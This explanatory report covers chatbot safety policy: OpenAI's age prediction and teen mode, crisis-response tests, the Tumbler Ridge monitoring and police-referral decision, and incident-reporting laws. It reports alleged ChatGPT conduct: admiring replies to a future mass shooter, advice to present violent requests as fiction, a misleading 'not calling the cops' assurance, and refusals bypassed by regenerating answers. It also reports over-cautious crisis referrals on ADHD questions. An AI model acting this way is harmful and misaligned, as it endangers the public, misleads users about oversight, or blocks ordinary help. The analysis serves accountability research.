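To apply stricter filters to teenagers, companies need to know which users are teenagers. A date of birth typed at sign-up is easy to falsify. In January 2026 OpenAI began using a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals that include how long the account has existed, when its owner is usually active, patterns of use and the stated age. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. An adult wrongly classified as under 18 can prove their age through the verification service Persona with a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country.

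Since 18 August 2026, OpenAI has placed users who say they are teenagers, or whom it estimates to be teenagers, in ChatGPT for Teens. It is a set of settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features for ages 13 to 17, rather than a separate model. It reduces graphic violence, sexual, romantic or violent role-play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and teenagers cannot switch this setting off. OpenAI's published rules for under-18s also forbid the model to suggest that it has feelings for the user or claim to be conscious.

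Age estimation has a threshold too, and it errs in both directions. In March 2026 The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said the system classed about 12% of minors as adults. With some 100 million under-age users a week, that would leave about 12 million without the teenage protections. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in the teen mode. If OpenAI lowered the threshold to catch more minors, it would also send more adults to Persona.

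The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the system with accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, its testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as middle-school homework and locker combinations, and told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen mode. OpenAI told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that it deliberately relies on several signals and may take up to two weeks, during which users get some added protections. The accounts might therefore have switched after the test ended. Still, two weeks is a long time for a child in crisis, and a parent who sees the chatbot address their child as a 13-year-old would naturally assume that the protections are on.

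### How chatbots answer vulnerable users

*DistressBench* consists of 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the user's part and a list of weighted criteria for each conversation, such as recognising the crisis and pointing to a suitable resource. The best of the 25 models met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%, while reference answers by clinicians met 98.7%. The models fell short mainly after recognising the crisis. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised it, the model left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified. In most of these conversations the model offered some other route to a human being, but in 5.5% it offered none at any point.

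*Beyond Simulations* (2026) also covers eating disorders and substance use. It compared Ash, a chatbot built for mental health, with six general models from late 2025, made by OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Ash produced potentially harmful content in 6.2% of its answers, while the general models ranged from 18% to 52%. That range suggests that developers' choices make a large difference even among general models.

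The broadest evidence on delusions comes from a test of 77 model variants released since May 2024, which Transluce, an independent research organisation, published in August 2026. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and examined 14 kinds of behaviour. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled when the signs were less clear, as in creative writing and role-play about suicide. According to InternetUA's *Провал захисту ШІ* (2026), OpenAI spoke of positive progress, and Anthropic said the analysis was valuable for improving classifiers that detect crises in real time.

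The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT as teenagers use it. It sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and half after. These included 390 different prompts on mental health, and three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided beforehand that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource. Testers recorded what each answer contained.

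| Content of the answers to the 201 prompts | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Contained at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and urged OpenAI to keep them off ChatGPT. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four warranted referrals, and it fell below the institute's 95% standard on suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis and mania. The share of answers naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% for depression. Answers about eating disorders never named a hotline before or after the launch, though they pointed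 to some resource more often after it.

The clinical reviewers judged many of ChatGPT's crisis answers sound. ChatGPT generally did not help with self-harm or extreme dieting, and it refused every explicitly romantic or sexual role-play in the test. It was less consistent with violence. In one case it declined to play out a scene in which a woman threatened herself with a gun, then continued the scene in the next sentence.

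The claim that the teen mode made matters worse is uncertain. A fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts out of 201, which is small for a system whose answers vary by chance. The drop in hotlines, about 20 prompts, is harder to attribute to chance. But the institute notes that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new settings may not be the cause. The institute also did not measure how far its testers agreed. The result after the launch was still poor, whether or not it was worse than before.

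OpenAI told Fried that the testing did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice. Its most specific objection was that much of the testing of parental alerts took place before the parents' and teenagers' accounts had finished linking. The institute answers that some of the accounts had been linked for longer than the three hours OpenAI says are necessary. The objection does not apply to the referral figures, because a teenager gets the teen mode with or without a linked parent. On referrals, OpenAI cited larger-scale data showing that under-18s saw more hotline resources during the period. Many who needed a hotline may still not have seen one, because displays also rise when more teenagers raise the subject or when ChatGPT shows hotlines unnecessarily. Publishing the data would help settle the matter. On the institute's independence, ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT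 for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

### What filtering costs

A strict filter can drive away the people it is meant to help. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) summarises a study in which mental health professionals defined five safe behaviours for a crisis and used them to assess six well-known models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Few of the models consistently kept the conversation open or gave practical support. In a follow-up study, the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further talk as the user showed more signs of suicidal thinking, which is contrary to good clinical practice. Someone who discloses suicidal thoughts and receives a phone number and a closed conversation may not try again. ChatGPT also asked fewer questions after the teen mode launched.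 Before the launch, almost all of its answers to the 201 crisis prompts contained a question, often about whether the teenager was safe at that moment, compared with 13% afterwards.

Over-caution also makes warnings less effective. The institute's psychiatrists thought that none of its 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in response to 27. A teenager who sees referrals after every question about concentration may stop reading them before one is needed. Over-caution also restricts adults, because a filter strict enough to block every disguised plea in a short story about suicide would also block requests from novelists.

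Age checks reduce everyone's privacy, because a system that looks for teenagers has to examine adults too. OpenAI says it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. It limits the loss of privacy when users verify their age through Persona, which deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. But adults who don't want OpenAI to infer their age from their habits can avoid it only by verifying with Persona, if that option is available for their account. For most people the loss of privacy is probably modest, but it is greater for those who use a chatbot to talk about things they would not attach to their name.

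### Filters and accountability

A filter may prevent a great deal of harm, but if its rules are secret, nobody outside the company can ask why it let one message through and stopped another. It starts to make the company accountable when the company publishes those rules, because outsiders can then hold the product to them. OpenAI's rules for under-18s forbid first-person violent role-play even when it is not graphic, so the institute could describe the scene with the gun as a breach of OpenAI's own standard and not merely as something its testers disliked.

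The next requirement is to publish error rates, and OpenAI has published some. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. For psychosis, mania and related problems, the figure rose from 27% to 92%. These disclosures are useful, particularly the 27%, because the public had been using that model. However, OpenAI wrote the standards, selected the conversations and ran the automated grading. The clinicians it consulted agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so the 91% figure depends partly on whose judgement the grader follows. OpenAI did not publish how often its classifiers flag harmless messages.

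Missed cases are especially hard to count, because the system that overlooked a conversation often also decides which conversations people review. *Beyond Simulations*, an audit of 20,000 real conversations, illustrates the problem. Among 800 conversations that reached one stage of the audit, clinicians found three about self-injury that lacked a crisis intervention, a rate of 0.38%. That rate excludes any cases the audit's own screening missed, so the researchers also had clinicians review 600 conversations drawn at random. A company could regularly publish the results of such random samples without helping people evade its filters.

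Outside testers need access to the product that people use. Most evaluators test models through an API, a connection for programmers, and the results may differ from those in the consumer app. Transluce obtained special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study these differences, and anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to their chatbots. Such access depends on the companies' goodwill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) warns that companies can quietly withdraw voluntary safeguards that no longer suit their business. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, wants Congress to require safety evaluations for minors, with published results. Some American states already require crisis protocols for companion chatbots, but a chatbot with such a protocol can still miss one referral in four.

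## Monitoring conversations and alerting police or family

Monitoring means reviewing conversations or whole accounts to find people who may be planning violence. A filter acts on one message or answer, so if it blocks a violent story, the person who asked for it still has an account and may still have a plan. After a review, a company may close the account, tell a parent or pass information to the police (a referral).

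### From the scan to the referral

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes three layers of automated detection. Fast classifiers score messages during the conversation. More thorough classifiers then re-examine the flagged exchanges, and they can be slower because no user is waiting for an answer by then. Companies also periodically run monitors over stored logs to find problems that the real-time classifiers cannot detect, such as one user asking for forty stories about shootings in six months.

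In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that when it detects a user who seems to be planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small team of human reviewers trained on its usage policies. If the user has broken the rules, the reviewers can act against the account, up to a ban. If they also find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI said it "may" refer the case to the police, which does not commit it to doing so. At that time it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

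| Step | Who decides at OpenAI | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | A classifier, at a threshold the company sets | Possible breach of the usage policy |
| Warning or ban | Trained reviewers | Actual breach of the usage policy |
| Referral to police | Reviewers, with mental health and behavioural experts helping in difficult cases | Credible and imminent risk of serious violence |
| Notice to a parent | Trained reviewers | Signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to the parent's |

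The threshold for banning a user is much lower than the threshold for a referral, so a company can ban someone it considers too dangerous to keep as a customer without telling anyone.

### Parents and trusted contacts

Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's, if the teenager agrees. When the system detects signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, reviewers look at the case. If they see acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, but does not share the conversation. Altman wrote the same month that the company would contact the authorities if a suicidal minor faced imminent harm and it could not reach the parents, which makes minors an exception to the rule against involving the police in cases of self-harm.

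The alert only helps families who have set it up, and parents who do not know that their child confides in ChatGPT have little reason to do so. It can also harm a teenager who has told a chatbot about violence at home, or about being gay in a family that would not accept it, because the parent may start asking questions. Withholding the conversation from the parent reduces this risk but does not remove it.

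In August 2025, OpenAI said it was considering letting adults name someone in advance whom ChatGPT could contact in a severe case. A trusted contact avoids most of the objections to calling the police or a parent, because users choose the person themselves, presumably while they are well. However, the most isolated users may have nobody to name. Someone who is planning to kill other people is also unlikely to sign up, so for violence the choice is usually between calling the police and telling no one.

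### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to alert the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Its misuse-detection systems, which look for uses that further violent activities, among other things, had flagged her account. The Logic, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that she had described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her to the police, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

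About two days after the ban, she switched to a second ChatGPT account and kept using it until the day of the attack, according to Claims Journal's *ChatGPT Told Alleged Canada Mass Shooter She'd Be 'Worshipped'* (2026).

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she shot dead five pupils and an educational assistant, wounded more than two dozen people, and killed herself. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026), citing court documents, reports that she had played out the scenario dozens of times with ChatGPT.

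Four Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February and were disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. The justice minister threatened legislation. In a letter to the ministers two days later, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, confirmed that an automated system had detected the shooter's account and that human reviewers had considered banning it and referring it to the police (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for telling the police.

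O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might pose a risk of imminent violence without ever mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. Under the new protocol, the company would refer the June account if it discovered the account today. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the automated systems' thresholds.

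O'Leary said OpenAI worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", so it may have loosened them before the shooting. She did not mention any review of the accounts it had closed under the stricter rule. A review in the autumn of 2025 might have brought up the June account again. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, evidently saw this gap. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that in March Solomon asked Altman to have the company reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and consider referring it to the national police force, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

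O'Leary described a system that looks for banned users who "seek to create a new account", and said that OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's second account only after her name became public. Claims Journal reports that she had opened that account in March 2024, more than a year before the ban, so a check on new registrations would not have caught it. OpenAI would have had to look for existing accounts belonging to the same person, for instance through a shared device or phone number, which would mean linking more data about all users.

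### Who decided not to call

Accounts differ on how OpenAI reached its decision in June 2025. The Logic reported that staff discussed the chats and decided not to report them because they saw no credible and immediate threat. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to two of the ministers, Owen and Hayes (2026) write that employees debated a referral and that the company's leadership then decided the threshold was not met.

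British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, claims that members of the company's safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province bases this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Mark Stacey is also suing OpenAI. His wife, Shannda Aviugana-Durand, was the educational assistant killed at the school. He alleges that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations Team recommended a referral to the RCMP and was refused twice, and that worries about the company's reputation and valuation played a part.

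EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a court motion on 6 December, denied that Altman was involved or that it wanted to protect its valuation, its image or a stock market listing. The reported denial does not cover the claim that investigators recommended a referral. Altman has apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge for the company's failure to report the chats. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI is liable.

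The remedy depends on which account is correct. If the reviewers applied the threshold as written and found nothing that met it, the threshold was wrong, and looser criteria may be enough. If the investigators wanted to call the police and executives stopped them, OpenAI also needs a rule about who makes the final decision, and O'Leary's letter does not contain one.

### What the chats allegedly contained

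In an amended complaint made public on 8 December 2026, Stacey quotes at length from the conversations. According to Claims Journal, Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT in December 2024 that she wanted to carry out a "historical shooting". In August and September 2025, on the second account, she asked how the news would cover her if she killed more than twenty people, and ChatGPT allegedly gave admiring answers. When it refused to continue a violent story, she could get it to comply by clicking the button that generates a new answer. Stacey also alleges that ChatGPT advised her to present violent requests as fiction.

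In one exchange about attacking shopping malls, ChatGPT allegedly told her that it was taking her seriously but was "not calling the cops". It could not guarantee that nobody would, because OpenAI's reviewers could have called the police at any time. Users who believe such a statement are also mistaken about who might read their conversations.

In its motion, OpenAI says the model declined more than 1,800 of her prompts and urged her to seek professional help in more than 500 messages, and that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school or any of the plaintiffs. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that ChatGPT had no safeguards, but a much weaker defence of the monitoring. Somebody should look at a user who receives 1,800 refusals, even if every refusal was correct. It is unclear how many of the refusals were on the second account, but a simple count of refusals per account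 would have been a useful signal on either.

### What Canada has proposed

The Canadian government introduced the Safe Social Media Act (House of Commons of Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026) on 10 June 2026. It would impose two duties relevant to cases like this one, but it would not require anyone to report a user to the police.

Under section 51, if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to commit an act that could cause death or serious injury, the chatbot must immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. In *Everything All At Once* (2026), the Canadian law professor Michael Geist calls this the direct legislative answer to Tumbler Ridge. The rule would fit a plain statement such as the one from December 2024, but it fits a long run of violent fiction less well, because a person who asks for a story has not, on the face of it, expressed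 an intention to do anything.

Section 58 requires each company to give a new Digital Safety Commission its criteria and processes for notifying the police, "if any". The company must also state how many notifications it made, to which forces and in what circumstances. It would publish most of this, except the circumstances and anything that could harm an investigation. The commission could see whether a threshold had changed and whether a company ever used it. However, companies would not have to report how many cases reviewers considered but decided not to refer, so the June 2025 decision would not have been counted. The government could add this requirement by regulation.

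The Government of British Columbia (2026) said the bill falls short of its request for "a clear national reporting threshold". The bill does provide for a review after five years, which must consider whether to make notifying the police compulsory. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) put the start of the committee hearings in the week of 16 November. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the minister responsible, Marc Miller, cited Tumbler Ridge in defence of the bill late that month, and the committee looks likely to amend it. For now, OpenAI's changes to its referrals in Canada depend on its own promises to the ministers.

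### Why most alarms are false

A threshold that would have caught Van Rootselaar would also catch other people, and how many depends partly on how rare such cases are. As a made-up example, suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 accounts belong to people planning violence. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, which would be very good performance.

- It flags 9 of the 10 real planners and misses one.
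- It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990 accounts, which is about 1,000 people.
- Of roughly 1,009 flags, 9 are correct, or fewer than one in a hundred.

A company that passed every flag to the police would send officers to about 111 innocent people for each real planner. Human reviewers therefore have to dismiss nearly all the flags and keep the few that matter. If they recognise 8 of the 9 real planners, the usefulness of the referrals depends on how often they mistake a false alarm for a real one.

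| False alarms that reviewers refer by mistake | Innocent people referred | Real planners referred | Share of referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8 | 7% |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 44% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 8 | 89% |

If reviewers wrongly referred only one in a hundred of the classifier's false alarms to the police, most of their referrals would still be mistaken. For nine in ten referrals to be correct, they could wrongly refer only about one false alarm in a thousand. They would have to make these judgments from chat logs, without knowing the users, some of whom write crime novels. They would also never see any user planning violence whose chats the classifier missed.

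The workload is large too. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. At the same rates, one pass over that many accounts would produce about 807,000 flags. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 134,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 67 people. At a 1% error rate, they would refer about 8,000 innocent people. Sidhu and colleagues note that such volumes of alerts burden human operators. A reviewer who has correctly dismissed a hundred cases in a row will also find it easy to dismiss the next one, even if the threat is real.

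This makes OpenAI's old threshold look more reasonable than it does in hindsight. Requiring a target, a means and a time keeps the share of correct referrals high but misses people who do not spell out their plans. Looser criteria catch more of those people but also lead to more visits to innocent people, as in the upper rows of the table. O'Leary told the ministers that the new criteria would have caught the June account. She did not say how many other accounts they would have caught, and without that number nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether the new criteria are sensible.

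### Suicidal users are far more numerous

Signs of suicidal planning are more common than the illustration's 10 people per million users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is 1,500 and 700 people per million users, or about 1.2 million and 560,000 people every week among 800 million users. The groups may overlap, and OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure.

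The same imaginary classifier would do much better here. It would correctly flag 1,350 of the 1,500 and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so 57% of its alarms would be right. But no company could have staff carefully read more than a million correct alarms a week, and no emergency service could respond to them all. Most of the people in these cases are also not about to attempt suicide, since an indicator of potential planning covers a wide range of danger.

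A company therefore has to respond to most of these cases within the conversation and reserve human review and calls to the family for a much smaller group. It could publish the size of that group to help parents understand whether an alert means their child is among the 1,500 in a million or among the five most worrying.

### What automated monitors miss

All these figures are valid only if the classifier is designed to detect the right thing. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, even though the companies constantly monitor their own systems.

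The figure covers production incidents, which are faults in a running service such as an outage or a run of failed requests, so it doesn't measure the share of dangerous conversations that a chatbot's monitors miss. Such faults are easier to define than a suicidal remark. The study could also include only incidents that someone eventually detected, so how many went undetected is unknown.

Chatbot companies are probably even less likely than cloud companies to learn of faults from their users. When a cloud service fails, paying customers complain within minutes. Users who enjoy violent stories will not report them, and people whom a flattering chatbot has convinced of a delusion will not complain either. Relatives might, but they rarely see the chats. OpenAI also learned of Van Rootselaar's second account from outside, through the attacker's name, after the attacker had died. A reporting channel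 for families, teachers and doctors would cost little and would not require the company to read anyone's conversations without cause. A vindictive former partner, for example, could abuse it, so a report should lead to a review and not straight to a ban.

### Whether a company should have to warn

The usual model for a duty to warn comes from psychotherapy. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a student told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. No one had warned her. The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, even if that means breaching confidentiality. The argument extends naturally to chatbots. The company may be the only party that knows of the threat, making a call takes it very little effort, and the people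 at risk cannot protect themselves from a threat they don't know about.

But a therapist knows the patient, has clinical training and faces this decision a few times in a career, while a chatbot company makes it about large numbers of strangers. The victim in *Tarasoff* was also identifiable, and OpenAI's point that the messages never mentioned the school or a plaintiff relies on that same requirement. Having an identifiable victim matters less when deciding whether to tell the police, who do not need a victim's name before they visit someone. They can also combine a referral with information the company lacks, such as earlier calls to the house or guns registered there. It is impossible to know whether a visit in June 2025 would have prevented an attack eight months later.

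Geist objects that compulsory reporting of private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. He prefers the bill's approach, which is to make companies disclose their own policies. An opinion piece, Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, argues that even this milder bill will lead companies to report too much, because its duties are vague and its fines large. Companies are now under pressure to call the police with or without the bill, since reporting an innocent user may anger a customer but failing to report a killer brings dozens of lawsuits. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* (2026) counted 37 claims in the Tumbler Ridge case.

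A mistaken call to the police may send armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis, or of a writer who was testing a plot. A malicious person could also cause such a visit on purpose by typing threats into someone else's account. Many users also tell a chatbot things they would not tell a doctor because they think no human will react, and those who learn otherwise may tell no one. It is hard to measure how many would do so, because people who keep quiet leave no record. The risk of silencing people is a good reason to treat suicidal thoughts, which mostly endanger the speaker, differently from threats against others.

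The privacy objection is stronger against a duty to search for dangerous users than against a duty to act on what staff have already found. In June 2025 OpenAI had already scanned Van Rootselaar's conversations, and its employees had read and discussed them. Van Rootselaar's privacy was largely gone by then, and a referral would have shared the conversations only with the police. A law could require companies to call the police only when human reviewers conclude that a user poses a credible risk of killing or seriously injuring someone. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told The Logic that if the government intervenes, it will have to set that threshold "very narrowly".

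A company that must report whatever its reviewers find can avoid the duty by reviewing less. Lawmakers could require a minimum level of monitoring, but that would bring back much of the surveillance Geist objects to. Alternatively, they could let companies decide what to report, but make them disclose how many cases their reviewers considered and declined to report, and let the commission examine a sample. That would intrude less on users than a general duty to search and report. It would also have allowed someone outside OpenAI to examine the June 2025 decision before the shooting, but only if the sample had included it.

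## Reporting incidents to authorities

A company that calls the police about a dangerous user has not told a regulator that the chatbot encouraged that user, or that other people are getting the same answers. OpenAI voluntarily published an account of its April 2025 update. The European Union and California have since begun to require some companies to report serious failures, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027.

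A mandatory rule must specify who reports, what event triggers the report, when it is due, who receives it, what it contains, how much of it the public sees and what a company risks by not reporting. Much of the disagreement is about the trigger. Sidhu and colleagues point out that none of these laws defines the general term "incident". Each defines a narrower term, and a company has to report only what fits it.

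### Europe's two duties

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, uses the term "serious incident". It covers any incident or malfunction in which an AI system causes one of these harms, whether directly or indirectly:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
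- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, meaning the companies that develop them and put them on the market, to report such events. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its purpose. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI built into products such as medical devices and toys.

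Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the deployer must report instead if it cannot reach the provider, for instance because it gets no answer within 24 hours.

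Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI. The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) does. Developers can sign the code or show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Signatories have 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the other categories. The code expressly includes mental health under serious harm to health. The period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

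Under the code, the first report gives the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the material documenting its involvement, the company's response and any recommendation to the authorities. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. OpenAI's second post on the sycophantic update was unusually frank for a voluntary account, but it covered only part of that list.

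### Which European duties apply now

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the rules that classify a system as high-risk now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) records the duty to report serious incidents, set out in Article 73, as in force since 2 August 2026, the original date for the listed uses. Both can be correct because the Omnibus postponed the classification rules but not Article 73. However, Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will apply to practically nobody until the classification rules take effect. Most systems already on the market by then will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly.

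The Omnibus did not change the duty on the largest models, which is the European duty that matters today for companies like OpenAI and Google. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duty has applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the AI Office's larger enforcement role among the main changes. Reports under Article 73 will go to the AI Office instead of a national authority when one company develops both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or when the system is built into a very large online platform. The AI Office can inspect such a company's offices, order it to explain its system and keep its data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. With these powers,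 the AI Office could ask follow-up questions about an incident, which readers of a post-mortem cannot do.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied to the developers of the most advanced models since 1 January 2026. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers four events:

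- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

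An analysis by the California State Assembly puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or damage of $1 billion. An incident report can be short, but it must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. According to McGuireWoods (2025), only the attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties of up to $1 million per violation also apply to false or misleading statements.

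New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, adopts California's definition. An earlier version would have tied reporting to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. The final act gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation.

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, largest models | California | New York |
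|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider, or the deployer if it cannot reach the provider | Developer of the model | Developer of a frontier model | Frontier developer with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours |
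| Recipient | National authority or AI Office | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority | State of New York |
| Applies from | December 2027 or August 2028, in practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### The OECD's common framework

These differences inconvenience companies that have to fill in several forms about one event, and make it hard to add up figures from different countries. In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, published a non-binding common reporting framework with 29 criteria, intended as a global benchmark.

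Its definition of an incident is wider than the legal ones. It includes any injury to a person's health, serious or not, breaches of labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to "communities". A "serious incident" is a narrower category, close to the one in the AI Act. An event that could cause harm but has not done so is a "hazard".

The OECD framework also collects different information. Sidhu and colleagues compare it with the Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, which identifies a product by its serial or batch number and software version, and covers harm to users. The OECD framework covers how people were using the system, whether it was a direct cause or a contributing factor, whether overreliance or deliberate misuse played a part, and which groups, such as children, it affected. This information is better suited to chatbots, because a serial number reveals little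 about a product whose system prompt may change overnight, and overreliance is a major part of many complaints about companion chatbots. However, the European Commission's form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), requires the company to give the date on which it realised that it had to report, separately from the dates of the incident and its detection. The public would have liked to know that date after several past incidents.

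### Three events under every rule

Suppose a sixteen-year-old in Lyon dies by suicide after months of conversations with a general-purpose chatbot, which the developer built on its own most capable model. The parents find the chats and write to the company on 1 March.

Article 73 would not apply even after December 2027, because a general-purpose chatbot is not on the list of high-risk uses, but the reporting duty for the largest models would apply. If the company has signed the code and at least suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the conversations contributed to the death, its first report is due by 11 March and its next by 8 April. If it has corrective measures in place on 1 June, the final report is due by 31 July. These dates depend on when the company learns of the case, which may be long after the death. One American family took five months to find their daughter's chats. Under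 the code, companies must also look for incidents in police reports, the press and social media rather than wait to be told about them.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not require a developer to report the same death in Los Angeles or New York. Nobody stole the model's weights, one death is far below the catastrophic threshold, and the developer has not lost control of its chatbot in any ordinary sense, since it can change or switch off the chatbot at any time.

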